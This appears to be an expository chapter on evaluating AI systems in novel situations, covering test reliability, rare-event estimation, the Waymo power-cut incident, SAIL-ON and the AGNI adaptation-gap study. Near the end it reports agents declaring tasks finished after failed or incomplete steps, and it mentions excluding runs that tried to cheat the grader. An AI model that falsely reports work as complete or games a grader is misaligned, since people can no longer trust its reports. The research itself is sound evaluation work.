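Testers also want to know whether a score on a sample of tasks would hold for other tasks of the same kind. Psychologists who study educational tests developed generalizability theory for this purpose. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for people taking tests, and Anand applies it to AI systems. The simplest version treats the score of one system on one task as a sum:

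score = overall average + system effect + task effect + system-by-task effect + error

The system effect is how much better or worse a system does than the average system, across all tasks. The task effect is how much easier or harder a task is than the average task, across all systems. The system-by-task effect, or interaction, is how much better or worse a system does on a particular task than its general ability and the task's difficulty would suggest. It captures uneven strengths, which a single ability score cannot represent. The error includes run-to-run noise.

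If all the systems attempt the same *n* tasks, the task effects are the same for all of them and don't change their ranking. The reliability of the scores is then

reliability = *V*s / (*V*s + *V*r / *n*)

where *V*s is the variance between systems and *V*r is the variance of the interaction and the error together. Reliability is near 1 if the differences in scores mostly reflect real differences between systems, and near 0 if they mostly reflect which tasks the testers happened to choose.

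Suppose *V*s is 0.02 and *V*r is 0.18. With 10 tasks, *V*r / *n* is 0.018, so the reliability is 0.02/0.038, or about 0.53. With 90 tasks, *V*r / *n* is 0.002 and the reliability is 0.02/0.022, or about 0.91. Anand also gives the smallest difference between two systems that testers can distinguish from chance as 1.96 times the square root of 2*V*r / *n*. Here, that difference is about 37 percentage points with 10 tasks and about 12 with 90.

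With a single task, the reliability is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. This is also the expected correlation between the systems' results on one task and another, so success on one task is only weak evidence of success on the next. Researchers found the same pattern in people. For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed physicians diagnosing simulated patients, and a physician's performance on one case was a poor predictor of their performance on the next. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (1993), Shavelson, Baxter and Gao studied schoolchildren doing practical tasks in science and mathematics. Children who did well on one task often did badly on another, and this caused more measurement error than disagreement between markers. Many medical schools now test students on a long series of short cases instead of a few long ones.

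Examiners cannot easily tell how much of this variance is interaction and how much is error, because a physician who has seen a case remembers it. An AI system can start again with no memory of its earlier attempt, so testers can measure the two separately. Suppose interaction accounts for 0.12 of the 0.18 and run-to-run noise for the other 0.06. With 50 runs of each system, testers could try 10 tasks five times each, which gives an error variance of 0.12/10 + 0.06/50, or 0.0132, and a reliability of about 0.60. They could instead try 50 different tasks once each, which gives an error variance of 0.18/50, or 0.0036, and a reliability of about 0.85. For a given number of runs, new tasks always give at least as high a reliability as repeats in this calculation. Repeats make sense when good tasks are hard to write, or when testers want to measure consistency itself.

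*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study before a large evaluation to estimate each source of variance. Testers can then calculate the expected error for different numbers of questions, wordings and repeats, and choose how many of each to use.

Adding more tasks does not remove every source of error. If a language model grades the answers, it may favour some systems over others, and that preference affects every question. Anand calculated that on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, a single grader from a panel of six current models could not give a reliability above about 0.80, however many questions the testers used. Adding a second grader would raise that limit.

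Reliability also depends on which systems the testers compare. If they compare only very similar systems, so that *V*s in the example falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the reliability with 90 tasks drops from 0.91 to 0.71. Leading AI models can be this similar. When Anand compared only ten of them, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. A benchmark that reliably separates strong systems from weak ones may therefore fail to rank the strongest.

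### Estimating what is missing from the sample

All these calculations use cases that someone has collected or generated. A method from wartime codebreaking gives an estimate of how much is missing. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, so it is known as the Good-Turing estimate:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

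Suppose a hotel records 1,000 guest requests and sorts them into kinds. Lost keys and taxis come up hundreds of times, but 12 kinds of request appear only once, such as a parcel sent to the wrong hotel. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

If the 1,000 requests were shuffled, the last one would be of a new kind only if no other request were like it. This is true of 12 of the 1,000, so the chance is 1.2%. The next real request is in nearly the same position as that last one, so its chance of being new is about the same.

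The estimate depends on how finely the hotel sorts its requests. If it counts a taxi at four in the morning and a taxi at five as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also varies by chance, since another 1,000 requests from the same guests might easily have contained six kinds that appeared only once, or 18. It does not show whether a new request will be hard, and most new requests may be easy for a receptionist who has never met them before.

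Testers often care more about failures they have not yet seen than about new kinds of case. A system that has completed *n* trials without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit of 3/*n* for that rate. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

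After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A system with a failure rate of 0.3% would complete 1,000 trials without failing about one time in 20. An owner who plans to use the system 100,000 times a year therefore cannot rule out 300 failures a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

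The two estimates can be combined. Suppose an AI agent handled all 1,000 hotel requests correctly. Its overall failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but almost all of the evidence comes from common requests, since only 12 of the successes were on kinds of request that came up once. For those 12 alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 25% on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 22%. An agent that fails on one in ten such requests would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time.

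Both methods assume that the cases are a random sample of what the system will meet, that one case does not affect another, and that the future resembles the past. Tasks in a fixed benchmark are usually not a random sample, because designers choose them for difficulty or variety rather than for how often they occur. A perfect score on 1,000 benchmark tasks therefore does not show that the failure rate in actual use is at most 0.3%.

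Even a perfect random sample is not enough if conditions later change. Suppose an agent has saved 1,000 reports without an error when an administrator makes the folder read-only. The 0.3% limit was correct while the folder accepted new files, but an agent that gives up at the error message will now fail every time. If the hotel starts to admit dogs, requests of a new kind may arrive every hour, whatever the records suggested. Neither formula includes information about folder permissions or hotel policy, so neither can be used to predict these changes.

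### Rare events on the road

These problems can be large in driving, where a developer can record many journeys without meeting the situations that matter most for safety. *The Illusion of Mastery* cites a Waymo collection of unusual driving scenes that occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily driving. If such scenes appeared in 0.03% of randomly chosen clips, a sample of 1,000 clips would have a 74% chance of containing none. A developer would need about 10,000 clips for a 95% chance of at least one, and far more to find any particular scene. Developers therefore collect rare scenes deliberately, but the resulting collection can't be used to estimate how often those scenes occur.

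The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken, such as when a camera system misclassifies a shadow as an obstacle. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the vehicle handles the scenario safely | Area 2: engineers know that the vehicle may behave dangerously |
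| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered the scenario, but the vehicle would handle it | Area 3: nobody has considered the scenario, and the vehicle may behave dangerously |

Engineers can write a test for each scenario in Area 2 and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They cannot write such tests for Area 3, so they drive long distances, generate random scenarios in simulation and monitor vehicles in use, hoping to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2. Because nobody can count the scenarios that remain in Area 3, engineers have to rely on judgement and on statistical estimates, which depend on assumptions.

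A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows the importance of the assumption that cases do not affect one another. According to Fortune (2025), a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to steer around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

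Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo already designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. In its first statement, the company acknowledged that some cars had stayed still for longer than usual, but did not explain why. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) later explained that a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it crosses at a dark light. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

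A backlog can grow quickly even if each request is easy to answer. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests from cars an hour but receives 150. After three hours, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait an hour and a half. A thousand successful crossings by cars that met dark traffic lights one at a time would be a fair test of the car, but wouldn't test what happens when hundreds of cars need the same team at once.

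Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and wrote that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. This suggests that the basic rule for dark lights worked, but the success rate is unknown because Waymo did not publish how many crossings failed or were delayed. Stanford CIS pointed out that some of the cars were also blocking other driverless taxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system for helping them treats each car separately.

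After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. In ISO 21448's terms, a citywide power cut is now a known scenario that engineers can test. An earthquake might combine unlit traffic lights with damaged roads and failed phone networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Ordinary driving records cannot provide this proof, because a major earthquake may not occur for decades. Developers would have to simulate one, and someone would have to judge whether the simulation had left out anything important.

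## What makes a situation novel to a system

A situation is novel only in comparison with something, whether a system's past experience, its assumptions or somebody's plans. A major earthquake would be new to a driverless taxi that had never driven through one, but not to engineers who had spent years planning for it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI agent whose model of the world limits missiles to a range of 50 km. A 51 km missile flight is novel to that agent, although anyone who works with missiles would expect their range to vary a little.

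Whether a change is novel depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes software that alters a simulated world of rooms and objects to test how agents cope. If the software flips the layout of the rooms, the change is novel to an agent that relies on a stored layout, but it may not be to an agent that measures distances with a laser sensor. Some novelties are also irrelevant to an agent's task. The height of a lamp is a new concept to a robot vacuum cleaner, but the robot can clean the floor without it.

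*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of the agent in them. A test designer can therefore describe a change without knowing anything about the agent. But the flipped rooms differ from the originals by the same amount for both of Goel and colleagues' agents, so this definition can't explain why only one agent would get lost.

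### The world, the observation and the agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate what happens in the world from what an agent observes and how it classifies what it observes. A state of the world, *w′*, is a world novelty if

min *D*(*w*, *w′*) > δ, taken over every *w* in *E*

Here *E* is the record of all the states the agent has experienced, *D* measures how much two states differ for the purposes of the task, and δ (delta) is a threshold. The condition is met when no past state is similar enough to the current one. An observation novelty meets the same condition, but with *D* comparing only what reaches the agent through its sensors or other inputs. Agent novelty occurs when the agent can't match its input to anything it recognises, or classes the input as new.

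Suppose the agent that writes the weekly sales report has only ever saved to folders that accept new files. When an administrator makes the folder read-only, the world becomes novel immediately. The observation becomes novel only when the agent tries to save and gets an error, because the list of files in the folder looks the same as last week. If the agent mistakes the error for a temporary fault and tries again, there is still no agent novelty, because it has wrongly matched the message to something familiar. Boult and colleagues call this an ignored novelty. The opposite mistake, a faux novelty, can occur when a transmission glitch makes an unchanged scene look strange.

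Ignoring a novelty is sometimes harmless. To find out when, Boult and colleagues use regret:

regret = loss from the agent's action − loss from the best possible action

They demonstrated it on CartPole, a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Their agent chose each push by simulating its effect with a physics model that it could not update. Changing the strength of the push made the simulations less accurate, but within reasonable limits the agent balanced the pole as well as before. It also coped with changes in gravity and pole length. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce its performance, because such a force affects which way the agent should push. No agent could have kept the pole up once that force exceeded the agent's own push.

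Regret also depends on how much the best possible agent can observe. If an invisible pendulum sometimes hit the pole, an agent could do everything right, given what it saw, and still fail. It would have no regret compared with the best agent that had the same observations, but some compared with an agent that knew where the pendulum was. Boult and colleagues call a novelty nuisance novelty when the two regrets differ in this way, and advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them in the scoring.

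Testers who use the framework have to choose *D*, δ and *E*, and their choices affect what counts as novel. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), for instance, counts new characters, writers and backgrounds as novelties in the world, but a new writer may not matter to someone who only wants a transcription.

### Unforeseen by whom?

A situation can be new to a system even if the developer prepared the system for exactly that situation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) therefore distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer.

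The difference matters because a developer can solve a problem in advance and write the solution into the program. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that when developers already know the form of the puzzles, the developers are the ones who pass the test. A large amount of training data can have a similar effect. Given unlimited examples of play, a program could master any video game by looking up the most similar recorded situation and copying the action that worked. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

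Chollet concludes that a test of flexibility should use tasks unknown to both the system and its developers. New levels of a familiar game are not enough, especially if developers have the program that generates the levels, because they can then produce as much training material as they like. Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI, which was later developed into ARC-AGI-3, has private test tasks.

However, the person who writes a test always knows what is in it. Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure for generating novelties from a defined set of states and changes forms a closed world, and so must omit some novelties. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that evaluating intelligence requires a fully open world, because a partially open one may shift attention to problem-specific skills. Xu still accepts partially open and closed worlds as research tools if researchers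 examine the assumptions behind their systems.

A scripted test can't show how often a system will fail in situations its testers never imagined. But if the testers keep a change secret, the developer can't prepare the system for that particular change, so the test can measure developer-aware generalization, at least for the kinds of change testers think of.

### DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

The first large attempt at such testing was SAIL-ON, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined a novel situation as one that breaks an assumption, stated or unstated, about the environment, the agents in it or their interactions.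 It criticised earlier research in which the people who built a system also invented the novelties for testing it. DARPA gave the two jobs to separate teams and had a government team check the results. The novelties had to be hard for both the AI systems and their builders to predict.

A working group sorted the novelties into eight levels, set out in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023). The examples in the table come from Chadwick and colleagues' simulated mission, in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition depot guarded by two missile launchers.

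| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A thing with no will of its own | A civilian town near the target |
| 2. Agents | Something that acts on its own goals | A launcher with longer-range missiles |
| 3. Actions | What another agent can do | A launcher that can move |
| 4. Relations | A fixed relationship between things | A launcher on more difficult terrain |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another | A damaged sensor that sends the jet false data |
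| 6. Rules | A constraint on everyone | A delay after every order to fire |
| 7. Goals | What another agent is trying to do | A launcher that hunts the jet instead of guarding the depot |
| 8. Events | A change that no agent caused | An enemy jet that appears in mid-mission |

A change at a higher level is not necessarily harder to notice or handle. In Chadwick and colleagues' scenario, a level 2 change, a longer missile range, was enough to defeat the agent. The agent did not detect the change and kept sending forces, which the launchers destroyed.

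A SAIL-ON trial began with normal tasks and switched to novel ones partway through. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) describe trials in which their agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three simple programs. In one game, the evaluators introduced a change, such as a new rent or a different order of properties, and kept it for the rest of the trial. They did not give the developers a list of possible changes.

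The evaluators scored detection and reaction separately. Detection was the share of trials in which the agent correctly reported a change, with no false alarm beforehand. The reaction score was based on how many games the agent won after the change. The table gives some of the results.

| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New kinds of object or action (hard) | 48% | 28.9% |
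| Different values, such as rents (medium) | 90% | 94.4% |
| Different values (hard) | 75% | 61.5% |
| Different positions or colour groups (hard) | 32% | 81.6% |

When the evaluators rearranged the board, the agent missed the change in about two trials out of three and still won more often than in the ordinary game. It could probably adjust without detecting the change because it calculated the value of each move from current information about the board. When the evaluators made hard changes to the kinds of object or action, the agent detected nearly half of them but won little more than 25% of games, the share expected for each of four equal players. A single combined score would have hidden both patterns. The 94.4% is also a reason for caution about the reaction score, because a change that happens to suit an agent raises its win rate regardless of how well it adapts.

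The developers knew that something would change but could not foresee what. They built the agent to track rents, the number of dice and the number of sides on each die, and it was much better at detecting changed values than new kinds of object. Developers of a deployed system get no such warning, so the first unforeseen situation it meets may be harder to handle than a SAIL-ON trial.

Another reason to test detection and reaction separately is that they need different tasks. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested agents on the video game Angry Birds, in which a player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered by blocks. They argue that a test of adaptation has to use tasks where the old solution no longer works. Detection is trivial in those tasks, because the agent only has to notice that its usual shot fails, so a fair test of detection needs tasks where the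 old solution still works. In the adaptation tests, human players did far better than the AI agents of the time and usually adapted faster.

### Grading the difficulty of a change

Evaluators in the Monopoly trials labelled each change easy, medium or hard, but the labels predicted the results poorly. When the evaluators changed positions or colour groups, the agent won 75% of games after easy changes, 78% after medium ones and 82% after hard ones. If testers can't grade a change independently, they can't tell whether a system adapted well or merely faced an easy change.

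Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, grade a change by comparing the solutions to a task before and after it. In Angry Birds, a solution is a series of shots that destroys all the pigs. For solutions with the same number of shots, they calculate

(solutions before − solutions after + total shift) / larger number of solutions

The shift is the distance, from 0 to 1, between an old solution and the nearest new one. Suppose ten single shots would clear a level before a change and six would afterwards, each with a shift of 0.1 from an old solution. The result is (10 − 6 + 0.6)/10, or 0.46. If a change creates many new solutions, the result can be negative, which means the task has become easier. The researchers then combine the results for all solution lengths into a single distance.

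They estimated this distance for 12 changes by having 50 agents play at random, then tested AI agents designed to handle novelty, using more than 1,000 levels for each change. These agents passed 39.5% of levels after changes the method graded easy, 38.7% after medium ones and 22.1% after hard ones. The grades correspond better to the drop in pass rate from before each change, which averaged about 1 percentage point for easy changes, 11 for medium ones and 19 for hard ones. But two of the five medium changes caused larger drops than two of the three hard ones. The method also needs a task that agents can sometimes solve by acting at random, which rules out most long office or programming tasks.

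How hard a change is to notice is a separate matter. Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, studied objects that look normal but behave differently, such as a block with less friction than usual. A player can only notice the difference if a shot makes the block slide. For each shot, the researchers calculate

*M* = (*N* − *n*) / *N*

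where *N* is the number of objects the player can hit and *n* is the number that would reveal the change if hit. If two of five possible targets would reveal it, *M* is 0.6. They add up *M* for each shot until at least one target would reveal the change, and divide by the number of birds. With four birds, the difficulty in this example is 0.6/4, or 0.15. If no target would have revealed anything on the first shot, that shot would have added 1, and the difficulty would have been 1.6/4, or 0.4. They average this figure with a second one, based on how many shots a player would need if they always chose the most informative target.

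Twenty volunteers tested the measure by playing ten ordinary levels for practice and then 15 altered levels, once each. In some altered levels the pigs fell more slowly, and in others the wood was bouncier or the stone was tougher. Players noticed all three changes most often in levels graded easy and least often in levels graded hard. Everyone noticed the slow pigs in the easy levels, and nobody did in the hard ones. Players also mostly needed more shots to report a change in levels with harder grades. The exception was the tougher stone, which took more shots to report in easy levels than in medium ones, partly because some players fired extra shots to make sure.

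Although the sample was small, this is good evidence that the arrangement of a scene affects whether people notice a change. But the measure assumes that the player knows exactly how everything normally moves. An agent that doesn't understand the ordinary game well might miss even an easy change, or report changes that never happened.

### When testers cannot inspect the training data

Boult and colleagues' definition depends on *E*, the record of what a system has experienced. For a language model, *E* includes an enormous amount of training text. Testers often can't inspect this text, so they can't rule out contamination.

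Machine-learning researchers traditionally divided a collection of examples at random, trained a model on one part and tested it on the other. They reused some of these tests for years with surprisingly little harm. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) reports that image-recognition models kept much the same ranking when researchers tested them on new images. But those models learned from a fixed set of examples that did not include the test. Language models learn from much of the internet, including published tests, and every major model that Sculley and colleagues examined showed detailed knowledge of standard test sets from Kaggle, a website that hosts AI competitions.

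Contamination is one form of leakage, which is any flaw that lets a system use information it shouldn't have. Leakage can be hard to spot. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files in order of their correct answers, so competitors could predict the answers from when the files were saved.

Sculley and colleagues propose novelty-based evaluation, in which no test task may be too similar to anything the model has seen. They picture a small ring around each training example, with every test task outside all the rings. They do not specify how to measure similarity or how wide the rings should be, though these choices determine which tasks count as novel. Suppose the training data contains a question about the speed of a train that travels 120 km in two hours. A narrow ring would allow a test question about a train that travels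 150 km in three hours, which a model could answer by copying the method. A wide enough ring would exclude every question about speed, and a still wider one would exclude all arithmetic. Testers also can't check whether a task falls outside the rings without access to the training data.

The proposal avoids this problem by using tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. In one Kaggle competition, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions before any laboratory had determined them, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. In another, the Konwinski Prize, the organisers freeze each submitted model for three months and then test it on software problems reported in the meantime. All the teams face the same tasks at the same time, so none can benefit from seeing an earlier team's test.

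The main drawback is that nobody can later repeat the test under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this, and treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over the internet to a model. By this rule, testers could use a set of questions only once on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Sculley and colleagues all work or have worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the case they make for competitions. But the argument about dates doesn't depend on who makes it, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew when its training ended.

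However, a new task need not break any of a model's assumptions. A newly written mathematics problem may be very hard, but it still comes in the usual form, with all the necessary information and a single correct answer. By contrast, an agent can fail in a familiar situation by assuming that a particular read-only folder accepts new files. The model's training data almost certainly includes many error messages from such folders, so the situation would fall inside one of Sculley and colleagues' rings. Testers can find such assumptions by studying a system's behavior instead of its training data, as Singh and colleagues did with their altered computer tasks.

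## Changing a familiar task in one respect

Singh and colleagues altered their tasks with a program called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection). It starts from the log of an agent's successful run, finds an assumption that the run relied on, and makes that assumption false. This produces a base task in its usual environment and a novel variant with that one condition changed. Both have the same instruction and grader. AGNI derives each change from something an agent did, whereas evaluators in the SAIL-ON trials drew their changes from general categories.

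### Building a novel variant

In one base task, an agent must start a server that records machine-learning experiments, train a small model and register it there. Successful agents started the server with *nohup*, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. In the novel variant, a script with the same name intercepts the command and prevents it from starting the server. The agent can still start the server with the original *nohup*, which remains on the computer, or without *nohup* at all.

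GPT-5.5 handles every step of building a variant. It first attempts the base task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails. GPT-5.5 then reads these runs alongside a reference solution, *S*, and lists the assumptions they rely on. An assumption may concern what the agent sees, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, or how the computer responds to its commands. For each kind that applies, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes. It then builds the most promising ones and writes an adapted solution, *S′*, for each.

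Many possible changes would make a poor test. Deleting a file that nobody needs has no effect, and deleting one that nobody can replace makes the task impossible. AGNI keeps a variant only if it passes four checks:

- The adapted solution succeeds in the changed environment, so *G*(*S′*, *E′*) = 1.
- The original solution fails there, so *G*(*S*, *E′*) = 0.
- GPT-5.5 solves the variant at least once in eight new attempts, without being told about the change.
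- Its successful runs show that it met the change and altered its method, and none of its runs shows an attempt to cheat the grader.

Singh and colleagues built pairs from three collections of terminal tasks. The test sets have 140 pairs from Endless Terminals (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Seven models attempted each task five times. Because the assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, they checked whether the changes affected the other models. In 91% to 99% of runs on novel variants, the agent used the component that had changed, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

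### The adaptation gap

The adaptation gap is the success rate on base tasks minus the success rate on their novel variants, both measured by pass@1. The table gives the two rates in percent.

| Model and developer | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 (Moonshot) | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
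| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 (xAI) | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (Mistral) | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| **Average** | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average gaps are 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Every model did worse on the variants in every test set.

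A small gap can be misleading when the base score is low, because the gap can't be larger than the base score. On TB-2, the gap is 12.4 points for Kimi-2.6 and 14.3 for Mistral-Large-3, but Kimi-2.6 lost 17% of its base score and Mistral-Large-3 lost 68%. Testers therefore need to report the base score with the gap, or divide the gap by the base score.

On ET-eval, the ranking of two models reversed. GPT-5.4-mini was 1.8 points ahead of Kimi-2.6 on base tasks and 12.8 points behind on the variants. Dividing by the base score does not remove the difference:

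- GPT-5.4-mini: (94.5 − 61.9) / 94.5 = 34.5% of its base score lost
- Kimi-2.6: (92.7 − 74.7) / 92.7 = 19.4% of its base score lost

The same two models also changed places on TB-2. On TB-Lite, Kimi-2.6 was ahead on both versions.

The comparison between these two models calls for caution because GPT-5.4-mini was one of two models whose scores Singh and colleagues used to sort candidate task pairs, so that each test set had a spread of easy and hard cases. A task pair could enter the set as an example of a large drop partly because GPT-5.4-mini happened to do badly on it, which would exaggerate that model's gap. In another reversal on ET-eval, which does not have this problem, GPT-OSS-120B was 6.7 points ahead of Grok-4.20 on base tasks and 6.1 points behind on the variants, although these two did not change places on the other test sets.

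A large difference in base score still helps predict which model will do better on the variants. The three models with the lowest base scores on each test set also had the lowest scores on the variants. When two models have similar base scores, however, those scores are a poor guide to which will do better on a changed task.

### Telling the agent what has changed

An agent may fail a novel variant because it never works out what has changed, or because the task is now harder even for an agent that knows. To separate these causes, Singh and colleagues ran the ET-eval variants again with a description of the change in the instruction, but no advice on how to deal with it. They define two measures:

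disclosure gain = success rate with the change disclosed − success rate on novel variants

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent saves 90% of its sales reports in ordinary folders and 50% in read-only ones. When its instructions mention the read-only setting, it saves 80% in those folders. The adaptation gap is 40 points (90 − 50), the disclosure gain is 30 points (80 − 50) and the recovery fraction is 0.75 (30/40). The remaining 10 points are lost because the task is harder, since the agent still has to restore access to the folder.

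Telling the models about the change in advance helped all seven, recovering between 59.2% and 82.1% of the gap, with an average of 71.7%. The average gap was 30.7 points, so roughly 22 points came from not knowing about the change in advance and roughly nine from the task being harder even when the agent knew. The 22 points combine the difficulties of noticing the change, working out its cause and abandoning a half-finished plan. Advance notice removes all three at once, so it can't show which matters most.

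*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. The researchers gave agents tools with faults they could work around, such as timing out or returning a renamed field. A language model wrote the tasks and human reviewers checked them. On a sample of 200 tasks, the faults lowered five models' scores by about 35 to 50 points each. When a model failed, the researchers let it try again with a brief hint about what was wrong, which recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the loss. Ten extra rounds without a hint added only 3.5 to 11.5 points, so most of the gain came from the hint rather than the second chance.

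The two recovery fractions measure slightly different things, because Tian and colleagues gave the hint after a failure, while Singh and colleagues disclosed the change at the start. Still, despite the different tasks and kinds of change, agents in both experiments could complete most of the work once they knew what was wrong.

A general warning is less useful than disclosure. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover, without saying which tool would fail or how. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked and 22% when one of them failed. The warning raised the second figure to 42%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with disclosure, but the result suggests that agents need more specific information than a warning that something may go wrong.

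### Where the runs failed

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the ET-eval runs by how far the agent had got in dealing with the change. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats a result as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the new condition well enough to guide a response, and *revises* its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

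GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs. GPT-5.5 reached a diagnosis in 78.5% of runs and made a successful revision in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 did so in 55.3% and 47.1%. So most of the difference between the models arose after they had noticed that something was wrong.

Even a strong model can notice a problem without resolving it. In one task, the model must count the errors, warnings and information messages in a set of log files. In the novel variant, the files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search finds none of the words. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted that the zeros looked suspicious, repeated the search and reported zero for all three. GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes in one of its runs, identified the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8.

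The labels also suggest a possible reason why GPT-5.4-mini fell behind Kimi-2.6. The two models repeated a failed approach at similar rates, in 15% and 18% of runs. But after one such retry, GPT-5.4-mini made another half the time, while Kimi-2.6 did so 6% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini also declared the task finished straight after a failed or incomplete step in 20% of runs, compared with 11% for Kimi-2.6.

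In all seven models, revisions that followed a diagnosis led to success more often than those that did not. For Grok-4.20, the success rate was 64% with a diagnosis and 20% without one. This evidence is weakened by the fact that GPT-5.5, which labelled the steps, could see whether each run had passed. The researchers told it not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but the outcome may still have influenced how it labelled ambiguous steps.

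Other experiments that did not rely on these labels found the same failure to act on unexpected information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) reports a test in which the computer contained a ready-made solution to the task. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. Some agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, so the difference may not be entirely a failure to react.

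In *StressWeb* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, agents also repeated an identical action at least once in 58.4% of runs on unaltered sites, and in 61.7% to 96.6% of runs on altered sites, depending on the alteration. Retrying is the right response to a temporary fault. Tian and colleagues found that models that retried more were not clearly better or worse overall, and concluded that success depends on whether the response fits the fault.

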